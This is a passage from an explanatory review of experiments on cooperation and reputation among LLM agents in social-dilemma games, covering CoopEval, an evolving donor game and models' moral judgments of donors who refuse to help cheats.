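| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
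| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

These figures are earnings, not cooperation rates, so a model can score well by exploiting others. Contracts move points between players, which is how both Gemini models scored above 1. The two Gemini models earned the most under repetition and the least under reputation, where Qwen came first.

The public goods game suggests why. In its first round under reputation, every configuration except the two Gemini ones withheld its contribution at least half the time. The Gemini configurations earned the least of the six, 1.007 and 1.010 points when agents saw only their partners' own records, barely above the 1 point for universal defection. With second-order information, both earned less than 1. Good conduct evidently went unrewarded here, but the game is a hard case for reputation because an agent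 can't withhold its contribution from one member of the group without also hurting the other.

*CoopEval* also simulates competition between models by giving those that earn more a growing share of the population. Competition raised the average score to between 0.99 and 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts, but lowered it to 0.021 with no arrangement. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, because it needs a fixed result for every pairing of models and the partners kept changing. The finding that competition favours cooperation therefore doesn't cover reputation. If the public goods results are a guide, competition could even reduce cooperation there, since it would remove the more cooperative Gemini models first.

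### Why more information did not help

The lower score with second-order information is odd, because this information helped in Vallinder and Hughes' donor game, where all agents ran on the same model.

The format of the history may explain this. The sample prompt for the prisoner's dilemma contains fourteen match reports, nested up to three levels deep, but they describe only six different matches, one of which appears four times. To judge whether a partner's defection was deserved, the agent has to find the right entry, work out which of A0 and A1 is the cooperative action, and check how the partner's opponent had played in the match before. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026), suggests that the additional history may have become clutter. He also notes that the agents had no way to agree on a shared norm for reading it, and calls the results "a starting point rather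 than a verdict".

The models could still cooperate when given these prompts. As a check, the researchers added the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates. The two kinds of reputation did better there than all the other arrangements, averaging 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5 points, compared with 3.67 for no arrangement. But an agent can play the stag hunt well without reading the history, as long as it expects others to cooperate. The result therefore shows that long histories don't stop models from cooperating when they have no temptation to cheat, but not that models can judge a partner's record.

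A simple test of the format would be to replace the history with a score, or with a sentence stating whether the partner's last defection was justified. Other formats can do better. For example, Zhu and colleagues found high cooperation among agents that could spread written gossip about one another.

### Less cooperation with partners who had just cooperated

Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round.

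The reward half of the reward gap (good record minus no record) was thus negative, while the punishment half (no record minus bad record) was large. A partner with a recent good deed still did better than a recent defector, so the overall gap was probably still positive, but all of it came from punishment. De Melo and colleagues found something similar with labels: their models mostly ignored a label unless it was bad.

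If this pattern held in a market, a seller would do best with no record. An honest seller with years of good ratings could be treated better by opening a new account, and a cheat would gain even more. Agents in *CoopEval* could not change their identity, so punishment still gave them a reason to cooperate.

However, the agents' lower willingness to cooperate with partners who had just cooperated may have come from their own earlier experiences rather than the partners' records. All the agents started together, so partners lacked a history only in the first round. By the time an agent met a partner who had just cooperated, it had already played other partners, some of whom had probably defected. A partner who cooperated in the last round may also have defected in one of the two rounds before it, which the agent could see and which may have made it less willing to cooperate.

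The same problem affects the size of the punishment effect, but not the difference between cooperators and defectors, since both appear only in later rounds. It is therefore fairly certain that the models withdrew cooperation from defectors, but much less certain that they treated a good record as worse than none. An experiment could settle this by adding newcomers midway through a game, when the other agents already have records and experience.

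Cooperating with a proven partner seems less risky than cooperating with a stranger, so even finding no reward for a good record would need explaining. One possible explanation is that the agents were told to maximise their own points. As in the tests with scored strangers, favouring a trustworthy partner in the prisoner's dilemma earns no extra points, and an agent that wants to protect its own record has just as much reason to cooperate with a stranger. Agents told to be fair might well have rewarded good partners more. But the instruction to maximise points is not unrealistic, because people who send an agent to buy something will usually want it to look after their interests.

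### The reasons the models gave

The researchers used GPT-5.2 to identify which of 15 kinds of justification appeared in each piece of the models' written reasoning. A single piece could contain several. This analysis excludes Gemini without reasoning because it gave only its answer.

Under reputation, the models expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions, far more than under any other arrangement. Some models, chiefly Gemini and Claude, occasionally explained that they were rewarding or punishing a partner's behaviour in repeated play, but none did so under reputation. There, the models often mentioned trust and their own influence on later play, but they did not say that a cooperative partner had earned good treatment.

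This fits the missing reward, though the reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its decision. The categories also overlap. An agent that defects because it expects a past defector to defect again is using the record, but a reader could classify its reasoning as uncertainty, trust or self-interest. The result suggests that the models used records mainly to predict what a partner would do. Such a prediction helps an honest agent only if its partner does best by cooperating with someone it expects to cooperate. In a single round of these games, that is true only of the investor in the trust game, who earns 10 points by investing fully with a player who shares and 6 by holding back.

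### Shorter records and an earlier end

In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also varied the number of rounds shown and the continuation probability, both of which change how much an agent loses by defecting. The table's second column shows the loss from one defection when the next partners all punish it, calculated as before. The gain from defecting is always 1.

| Rounds shown, chance of another round | Loss from one defection | Reputation, own record | Reputation, second-order | Repetition |
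|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds, 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 3 rounds, 0.7 | 1.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 3 rounds, 0.8 | 1.95 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 4 rounds, 0.8 | 2.36 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 3 rounds, 0.9 | 2.44 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

Under reputation, cooperation tended to be higher where the incentive was weaker. The researchers call this counterintuitive and suggest that the models may have trouble with long histories. That could explain the effect of the window but not the effect of the continuation probability.

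The weighting of rounds offers a simpler explanation for the latter. The first round makes up about 30% of the score when the chance of another round is 0.7, about 20% when it is 0.8, and little more than 10% when it is 0.9. If agents cooperate most in the first round, before anyone has a record, a lower continuation probability raises the score even if no agent changes its behaviour. For example, if agents cooperate 80% of the time in the first round and 30% afterwards, the score is 0.45 at a continuation probability of 0.7 and roughly 0.35 at 0.9. This would account for about half of the drop from 0.54 to 0.32 in the third column.

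The rest of the pattern is weak. The standard setting of three rounds and 0.8 gave the lowest score in two of the three columns, including repetition, where nothing else seemed to matter. Unlucky runs at that setting could explain this. Most of the other differences are small compared with the margins of error. Second-order information also scored higher in two of the five settings, which is another reason to doubt that it is generally harmful.

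The table does show that the models failed to respond to a stronger incentive. Agents that worked out how a bad record would hurt them should have cooperated more when the record lasted longer, but these models did not.

### How people compare

*CoopEval* contrasts the weak results for reputation with an experiment on people, *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity* (Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues, 2001), and takes it to suggest that people give more when reciprocity is indirect. The experiment gives little support for this contrast. According to *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity* (Stanca, 2007), it was a trust game in which some receivers could return money to their own sender and others only to a different sender. Senders gave more when their own receiver could repay them. Receivers returned a larger share in the indirect version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

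More importantly, receivers in the indirect version did not know how much the other sender had given, so they could pass on the kindness they had received but could not reward that sender for past giving. In CoopEval, the partner's record was the main thing agents had to go on.

Two other experiments found behaviour closer to that of the models. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2002), in *How Effective are Online Reputation Mechanisms?*, had people trade in a market with feedback on past conduct, a market without it, and a market where the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. Feedback made trade considerably more efficient, but it induced less trust and less trustworthy behaviour than repeated dealings did. With feedback, part of the benefit of a seller's honesty goes to strangers who trade with that seller later or who come to trust the market more, whereas fixed partners keep the benefit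 between them. People, like the models, thus responded more to repetition than to reputation. People also seem to give personal experience more weight than hearsay. Molleman, Van den Broek and Egas (2013) found that when the two conflict, most decisions to help follow experience.

People use the records they get differently from the models. In *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005), 192 students played 14 rounds of a donor game. Giving cost either $0.25 or $0.75, and the recipient got $1.25. Donors gave 71.1% of the time to recipients who had given when they were last the donor, and 37.4% of the time to those who had kept the money. Second-order information raised giving further at both costs, whereas in CoopEval it was associated with less cooperation. The students' record was much easier to read, since it covered only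 the recipient's last decision and, with second-order information, the last decision of the person affected by that decision.

How the students themselves had been treated mattered as much as the recipient's record. Those who had received a gift the last time they were the recipient gave 71.0% of the time, and those who had received nothing gave 32.9%. If the models react similarly, a few early defections would make them less generous to everyone they met afterwards, including partners who had always cooperated.

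## A donor game played over ten generations of agents

The agents in *CoopEval* had 15 rounds to start trusting one another, and under reputation they mostly failed. Vallinder and Hughes gave agents much longer, in a donor game where the most successful agents pass their strategies on to newcomers over ten generations. Their paper opened this line of research in December 2024, and a short conference version followed in 2025. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models, so the rankings are out of date. The experiment still shows how agents might come to reward good records and how hard this is to detect.

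### The design

Each run uses 12 agents, all on the same model. Every agent starts with 10 units, reads the rules and writes a one-sentence strategy. In each round, the program pairs the agents. Each donor can give away any share of its units, and the recipient gets double that amount. Donors and recipients then swap roles and get new partners. The game lasts 12 rounds, but the agents are not told this. Under the rules, each agent's goal is to finish with as many units as possible, and the better-performing half survives.

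After the last round, the six richest agents go on to the next generation. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and final scores, then write their own versions. An agent that receives in the last round has an advantage over one that gives, so the researchers run each game twice, reversing the roles the second time, and average the results. They run all ten generations five times for each model.

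Vallinder and Hughes say that no agent ever meets a former partner. This can't be strictly true, because each agent plays 12 rounds with only 11 possible partners, and the alternating roles reduce those to six. The repeat meetings probably made little difference, since the instructions for each donation do not show how the recipient treated that donor before.

### What a donor sees

One published example comes from round 4 of the third generation. The donor has 74 units. Its instructions repeat its own strategy, which is to begin with a moderate donation and then give more to generous agents and less to untrustworthy ones. They also say that the recipient, here called A, has 56 units, and they give this record:

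- In round 3, A gave 60% of its units to B.
- In round 2, B gave 50% of its units to C.
- In round 1, C gave 50% of its units to another agent.

The donor then reasons briefly and names an amount. Only the first line describes the recipient's own conduct, and it never covers more than one act. The second line is second-order information, which could show whether B deserved A's help, and the third could do the same for C.

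### Growth in three runs out of fifteen

The researchers measure cooperation by the average number of units agents hold at the end. This average exaggerates differences in behaviour because donations compound. The table shows what the average would be if every donor always gave the same share.

| Share given by every donor | Average units at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 37 |
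| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Cooperation grew reliably over the generations only among Claude agents. Some Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed, and all five GPT-4o runs declined. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview with the two researchers, the host puts the final totals at about 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude, a few hundred for Gemini and almost nothing for GPT-4o. By those figures, Claude agents ended up roughly ten times as rich as Gemini agents. The table suggests a much smaller difference in giving, with Claude agents donating about three-quarters of their units and Gemini agents a little under half.

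Even with Claude, cooperation grew substantially in only three of the five runs. The average donation in the first generation was 50%, 53% and 54% in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society whose initial donations fall below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection.

This is plausible because several of Claude's first-generation strategies were to give the average of the three donations in the record, and agents that copy the donations they see will tend to stay near the level at which they began. However, five runs are weak evidence, because the two failures would be the two lowest starters one time in ten even if the starting level had no effect. Ten more Claude runs could have tested the idea, but the researchers plotted them without reporting their starting donations.

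A generous start can be a disadvantage in some games. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes societies of agents that harvest a shared lake. Some societies began with altruistic beliefs and others with selfish ones. The altruistic societies did better in a harsh environment. In a rich environment, smaller models often survived longer if they began selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes harvested too little and starved.

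### How an evolved strategy uses the record

Vallinder and Hughes publish the strategy of a randomly chosen Claude agent from the tenth generation. The agent first donates 62%. After that, it averages the donations in the record, weighting A's at 76%, B's at 19% and C's at 5%, and adds 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89%. If A gave less than 24%, a harsher rule sets the donation at 47% minus A's shortfall from 24%, with a minimum of 25%. The strategy also includes small random adjustments and increases in later rounds.

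The weighted average for the record in the example above is 0.76 × 60 + 0.19 × 50 + 0.05 × 50 = 57.6%. Adding 19 points gives 76.6%, so a donor with 74 units would give about 57, and A would receive 113. The next table changes only A's last donation and leaves out the small adjustments.

| A's last donation | Donation to A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 89% |

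Under this strategy as written, a very generous agent gets 89%, an agent with no record gets 62% and one that gave nothing gets 25%. The reward gap is therefore 64 points, of which 27 are reward and 37 are punishment. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, agents with a good record did no better than agents without one.

The strategies also changed in a way that made generosity more profitable. A's own donation has a weight of one third in the three published first-generation Claude strategies, and of 76%, 85% or 90% in the three from the tenth generation. Suppose an agent gives away one extra unit, and the next donor it meets is as rich as it was. Under the early strategies, that donor gives a third of a unit more, which doubling turns into 0.67 units, less than the agent gave away. With a weight of 76%, the agent gets back 1.52 units.

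An agent that never gave anything would do badly against this strategy. If the others gave one another 89% and gave this agent 25%, it would end the game with a little over half as much as they did. But when everyone else gives 89%, an agent can cut its own donations to 64% and still receive the full 89% because of the cap, so it would end up richer than the more generous agents.

The strategy also uses second-order information in a way that discourages punishment. Suppose most agents give 89%, and A gave only 25% last time. A now gets 59% if its partner B had been generous, but only 42% if B had given nothing, because B's bad conduct lowers the average. Under standing or stern judging, an agent that refuses a cheat keeps its good reputation, but here it receives less than an agent that shortchanges someone generous. Claude agents may not have followed the formula this closely in practice.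 In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Hughes reports preliminary tests in which Claude punished justified and unjustified refusals about equally.

### Rewarding good records, or simply being generous

Even if a strategy reacts to records, those reactions may not be what made cooperation grow. If all 12 agents followed the strategy above, their donations would reach the 89% cap within a few rounds. Every record would then look equally good, and all agents would receive the same amount. Agents that always gave 89% without reading the records would produce the same totals.

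Looking at which agents survive can help distinguish the two explanations. Generous agents should get richer if agents reward good records, but stingy agents should get richer if all agents are treated alike, because they keep more of their own units. Vallinder and Hughes checked this in the best run of each model. In six of the ten generations of the Claude run, the survivors had given more than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations in the GPT-4o run. The GPT-4o result is what one would expect if generosity went unrewarded. The Claude result suggests that something made up for the units given away, but it is also close to what chance would produce. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak.

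Alternatively, Claude agents may have become more generous each time they rewrote the advice. In the best Claude run, the average donation rose by 4.35% per generation, and newcomers often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read. In the GPT-4o run, the average donation fell by 1.65% per generation, and newcomers often gave less. If Claude tends to make any strategy a little more generous and GPT-4o tends to make it more cautious, donations could rise among Claude agents and fall among GPT-4o agents without any reward for good conduct. The 2024 paper raises this possibility and reports that its data are consistent with it. The conference version mentions only Claude's generous start and the better survival of generous agents.

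It is unclear how much of Claude's growing generosity came from selection, because the donor game had no control in which agents rewrote their strategies without the richest being selected. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in an experiment on arithmetic. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered calculation problems, and the program replaced bankrupt agents with rewritten versions of profitable ones. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the control, where the program removed and copied agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The increase in the control was not statistically significant with ten runs, but taken at face value, it means that rewriting alone produced about half of the improvement.

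The best evidence that records mattered comes from shortening them. When donors saw only A's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and the weak growth among Gemini agents disappeared. Agents that ignored the record would not have reacted. But Vallinder and Hughes point out that a donor also learns more from a longer record about how generous the whole society is. A donor that gives whatever seems normal would therefore react too, even if it had no interest in rewarding A.

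Other variations suggest that a model's general inclination to give matters more than the payoffs. Multiplying donations by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2 did not change the overall pattern, and GPT-4o agents still gave less over time even when recipients got three times what donors gave up. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Vallinder says that reminding GPT-4o that others would return its cooperation had surprisingly little effect. Giving all the agents a cooperative personality made GPT-4o much more generous, but its donations still did not grow from one generation to the next.

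The experiment can't fully distinguish between the two explanations because donors always saw at least one true act by the recipient. A cleaner test would sometimes show donors another agent's record instead. They would still learn how generous the society was, but agents would no longer be rewarded for their own good conduct. If cooperation grew just as much, rewards for good records could not be the cause.

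### Costly punishment

In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Unlike withholding a gift, this leaves both players with fewer units. Experiments with people have found that such punishment can support cooperation.

Claude agents ended up richer in this version, and more of their runs showed strong growth. GPT-4o changed little. Gemini agents became much poorer because they punished in 14.29% of encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o and 0.06% for Claude.

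Claude punished so rarely that the punishments themselves can hardly explain its gain. A run contains 1,440 encounters (six pairs, 12 rounds, ten generations and two plays of each game), so 0.06% over five runs is about four punishments. The threat of punishment may have been enough, since the instructions warned agents that others might punish them too. Or this set of Claude runs may simply have begun with more generous strategies, given how much the results varied from run to run.

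*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no benefit from punishment in a public goods game, at any model size tested. In people, the option to punish raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. The models often punished the wrong players. The amount of punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to how much it punished others in the next round, whereas human free riders tend to retaliate against those who punish them.

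### The unknown last round

Zhu and colleagues object that this donor game has a fixed number of rounds, and they proved that cooperation among self-interested agents breaks down in such games. But the proof requires agents to know when the game will end, and Vallinder and Hughes did not tell them. Because donations are doubled, Zhu and colleagues' condition for cooperation in an open-ended game is met if an agent thinks the chance of another round is at least one half. Some evolved Claude strategies clearly allowed for a longer game. One was to raise donations until round 15 and lower them afterwards.

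This answers the objection as it applies to the agents' reasoning, but selection could still undermine cooperation. Donors see the number of the current round, and every game ends after round 12. A strategy that happened to give nothing in the last round would make its owner richer and more likely to survive, even if no agent understood why. A run produces only 66 strategies, so such a strategy may never have appeared. Over many more generations it could appear and spread, and later strategies could then stop giving in earlier rounds too.

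### Newer models and mixed societies

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this donor game with models from 2025 or 2026, although the original Claude runs cost only $10.21 each. The closest studies use other games and suggest that the ranking of the three companies' models has not lasted.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write cooperative, neutral and aggressive strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A simulation then let the more successful kinds spread through a population of 12 until only one kind was left. When all three kinds were equally common at the start, cooperative strategies took over in 53% of simulations for GPT-5.4 Mini, 49% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the models had criticised and revised their own strategies, GPT-5.4 Mini's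 figure rose to 70%, while none of the others exceeded 47%. GPT-5.4 Mini ranked first in both cases, whereas OpenAI's older model had ranked last in the donor game.

That does not mean newer OpenAI models would reward a stranger's good record. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds with the same partner, so the simulation tests direct reciprocity. The models were also told what kinds of strategies to write, including aggressive ones, whereas agents in the donor game chose their own approach. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between companies and between generations of models, which is a good reason not to assume the 2024 results apply to current agents.

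Real markets will also mix agents from different companies. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Vallinder describes trying this once in the donor game. The first generation had four agents of each model, and each later generation added six more, two of each. The mixed society did only slightly better than GPT-4o alone, and its results declined a little over time. Vallinder thinks the GPT-4o agents first took advantage of the more generous ones, which then became less generous. If so, the other agents reacted to bad conduct, but not enough to sustain cooperation. The design also worked against them by adding two new GPT-4o agents each generation, however poorly the earlier ones had done.

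*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger mixed population, with strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. It simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the common good. The users then tended to copy others who earned more. In the larger groups, of 64 players, most users ended up with selfish agents, and everyone earned less than they could have. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out a selfish agent, and a cooperative one could not build up a good record.

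## How models judge someone who refuses to help a cheat

Most records in the experiments so far were lists of past moves or scores that a program calculated from those moves by a fixed rule. On a real platform, somebody often has to decide whether an act deserves a good or a bad mark, and a language model could do that job. Refusing to help a cheat is especially hard to judge because it looks just like selfishness.

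In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge someone who refuses to help a cheat. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and all are now outdated. The researchers had in mind people who ask a model for its opinion of others, but a model that keeps the ratings on a platform for agents would have to make the same kind of judgment.

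### The scenarios

Each prompt describes two people, a donor and a recipient, and tells the model that it already has a good or a bad opinion of the recipient. The donor then either helps the recipient or doesn't, and the model has to report whether its opinion of the donor is now good or bad.

The prompts combine five wordings, 16 names from four world regions, and nine contexts. One context gives no background. The others range from a vague request for help to a person who needs money to eat, and some state that the recipient gains more from the help than the donor gives up. The combinations make 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each pairing of an action with a recipient's reputation.

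A model's norm consists of four probabilities, each the share of "good" answers in one of the four pairings. The table shows how often twelve of the models called the donor good, with three standard norms at the top for comparison.

| Norm or model | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
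| Simple standing | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stern judging | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.1% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0.4% | 95.6% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 14.2% | 100% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 3.2% | 100% | 31.1% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 14.5% | 99.6% | 62.1% |
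| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 2.5% | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 19.7% | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 2.5% | 62.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 25.0% | 97.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2.2% | 26.5% | 82.6% |

The models largely agree about good recipients. Nineteen of the 21 always approved of helping them, and all but one disapproved in at least 75% of cases when someone refused to help them. The exception, Llama 2 7B, approved of nearly everybody.

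The models disagree about bad recipients. Fifteen models approved of helping them at least 95% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B did so only 26.5% of the time, making it the only model close to stern judging. Approval of refusing to help them ranged from 0.7% to 83.5%, with ten models above 50% and eleven below. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B lean towards a harsher norm called shunning, under which only helping a good recipient earns a good name, so a donor who meets a cheat loses its good name whatever it does.

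These figures are less certain for two reasons. The prompts call the recipient "bad" without giving a reason, so a model may have interpreted the word as meaning rude or lazy rather than dishonest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 also often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused to help, so their figures for donors who refused cover only the scenarios they did judge.

### One refusal under two norms

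Suppose Olivia refuses to help Kevin, a known cheat. Liam, who helps only people with a good reputation, must then decide whether to help her.

Under image scoring, Olivia now has a bad reputation, so Liam refuses to help her. That gives Liam a bad reputation too, and the next donor who meets him will refuse him, so Olivia's one justified refusal starts a chain of refusals. Under simple standing, Olivia keeps her good reputation, Liam helps her and keeps his, and only Kevin gets no help.

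Going by the models' actual probabilities, whether Olivia should have helped Kevin depends on which model is the judge. Assume that helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 5 to the recipient, and that Liam is sure to know Olivia's reputation. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, she does much better by helping the cheat. Refusing Kevin leaves her a 13.5% chance of help from Liam, worth about 0.7 on average, while helping him gives her a 95.6% chance, worth about 3.8 after subtracting the unit she gave up. With DeepSeek R1 as the judge, she does slightly better by refusing, which is worth 3.4 compared with 3.2 for helping.

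### How much cooperation each norm sustains

Pires and colleagues then put the norms into a simulated population of 100 agents that play the donor game. Each agent follows one of three fixed strategies, with no language model choosing its moves: always help, never help, or help only recipients with a good reputation. Everyone outside an encounter observes it and adopts the language model's opinion of the donor. Donors who mean to help fail 1% of the time, and observers misremember a reputation equally often. Agents tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally switch strategy at random.

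The researchers calculated how much time such a population spends in each possible mix of the three strategies, and used this to work out how often donors help in the long run. If the recipient gains five times what the donor gives up and everyone shares the same opinion of each agent, donors help in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the 21 models fall between image scoring and simple standing.

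Stern judging does best because unconditional helpers lose their good reputation when they help a cheat. Under simple standing, these helpers keep their good reputation and can spread, which allows cheats to return.

These four figures assume that models always judge correctly how donors treat good recipients. A model that excuses donors who refuse to help good recipients weakens the incentive to help them, so it reduces cooperation more than its position between the norms suggests. GPT-4o is fairly close to simple standing, but the population using its judgments cooperated little because donors who refused a good recipient kept a good reputation 19.7% of the time. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash led to very different levels of cooperation because Gemini excused 25% of such refusals and Phi-4 only 2.9%.

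The simulation also assumes that everyone fully accepts the model's opinion. Real agents could ignore a rating or weigh it against their own experience, and they could choose from far more than three strategies. The percentages are therefore better for comparing norms than for predicting how much agents would cooperate.

### Judges from different makers

All agents in the simulation consult the same model. In a market where agents come from different companies, several models might write ratings into one shared record, and an agent facing a cheat might then have no option that they all approve of. Phi-3.5 Mini approves of helping the cheat 100% of the time and of refusing 3% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B approves of helping 26.5% of the time and of refusing 82.6% of the time. If the two models are equally likely to judge the agent, helping the cheat is safer for its reputation, which stays good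 63% of the time if it helps and 43% if it refuses.

Readers of a reputation record can't tell what a bad mark means unless the record names the model that gave it. A bad mark from Phi-3.5 Mini means little more than that the agent refused to help somebody, while one from Llama 3.3 70B may mean that the agent helped a cheat.

If agents see only the history and judge it for themselves, they may disagree about the same partner, and the disagreement can spread. For example, when Olivia meets Kevin, one observer may think he is good and another may think he is bad.

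- Under image scoring, they still agree about Olivia, because Kevin's reputation doesn't count.
- Under simple standing, they agree about her if she helps him and disagree if she refuses.
- Under stern judging, they disagree about her whatever she does.

Pires and colleagues also simulated the case where every observer applies the same norm but holds private opinions. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell from the highest level to almost zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, kept cooperation at a moderate level. Occasional errors and randomness in a model's own judgments were enough to cause the collapse, even with no differences between makers' models.

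Theorists agree that stern judging does badly when opinions are private, but disagree about what works instead. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) predicts that simple standing plays a key role, whereas Pires and colleagues found that only norms close to image scoring sustained any cooperation. The results may differ because the 2023 paper tests whether a cooperative population can resist invaders, while Pires and colleagues let all three strategies keep arising and competing.

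In a population of agents from a few companies, opinions would probably be somewhere between fully shared and fully private, since agents running on the same model should often judge alike. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) describes human societies similarly, as made up of groups whose members may share a view of others' reputations, and even a norm, that other groups reject. Pires and colleagues list populations with several models as future work.

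This disagreement may also help explain why second-order information did not raise cooperation in *CoopEval*, where different models each had to interpret the same histories. Models have more room to disagree the more a judgment depends on what a partner's partners did. Having observers revise their opinion of the recipient as well as the donor after each act might reduce this disagreement. Kobe University (2026) reports that, in a theoretical model, this brings observers' opinions closer together and makes cooperation easier to sustain.

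### What changes a model's judgment

In most model families, newer or larger versions were more willing to excuse a donor who refused a bad recipient. Approval of these refusals rose from 31.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 68.5% for GPT-4o, and from 3.0% for Phi-3.5 Mini to 52.9% for Phi-4. Pires and colleagues read this as a move from image scoring towards simple standing. But part of the rise is leniency, because GPT-4o also excused more refusals of good recipients (19.7%, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo). DeepSeek R1 improved more clearly on DeepSeek V3, excusing more refusals of bad recipients and fewer refusals of good ones. In the Gemma models, however, approval of refusing a bad recipient fell from 49.7% in the 9-billion-parameter version to 0.7% in the 27-billion one.

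The context affected the labels more than the names did. Averaged over all models, donors who refused a bad recipient were almost 40% less likely to get a good label when the prompt described a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits than when it was vague. Changing the names shifted the averages by up to nearly 10%. For example, a woman who refused a man got a good label more often than a man who refused a woman. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small were fairly consistent, while Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied a lot. If a platform used such a model to rate agents, an agent's name could affect its rating.

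The researchers also tried to steer four of the models by adding a sentence to the prompt. Two of the sentences they tried had unpredictable effects. Asking the model what it would have done in the donor's place raised Phi-4's approval of refusing a bad recipient from 52.9% to 84.4%, but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 20.6% to 13.6%. Asking what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged the same way led Llama 3.1 8B to condemn almost everything, and its approval of helping a good recipient fell from 84.7% to 1.8%.

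The other two sentences, which stated a purpose, had more consistent effects. Asking whether the label would reward cooperation and discourage refusals made all four models judge refusals to help bad recipients more strictly. When the stated goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved closer to image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping a bad recipient, for instance, rose from 62.0% to 86.9%, and its approval of refusing one fell from 69.9% to 44.3%.

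That second change may reduce the cooperation it was meant to increase. When reputations are shared in the simulation, image scoring sustains less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging. It has an advantage only when opinions are private. Pires and colleagues did not simulate the altered norms, so their effect on cooperation is unknown.

### Newer models

Recent studies of general moral judgment show a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), frontier models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same ethical label 91.2% of the time on average. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models all agreed on 79 scenarios and split on 21, mostly cases that people also dispute. Reasoning before answering reduced disagreement on those 21 but created some on easy scenarios. In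 *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), pairs drawn from four somewhat older models agreed only 63.4% to 77.3% of the time on everyday dilemmas. None of these tests involved donors and cheats, but they suggest that high average agreement can hide disagreement on contested cases.

In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating Pires and colleagues' test on newer models. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-player public goods game, 50 times for each combination of action and reputations. By default, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much like image scoring. This differs from what the trend in the older models would suggest. However, the descriptions were more abstract than those of Pires and colleagues, and a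 player who withholds because of one cheat also hurts the third player.

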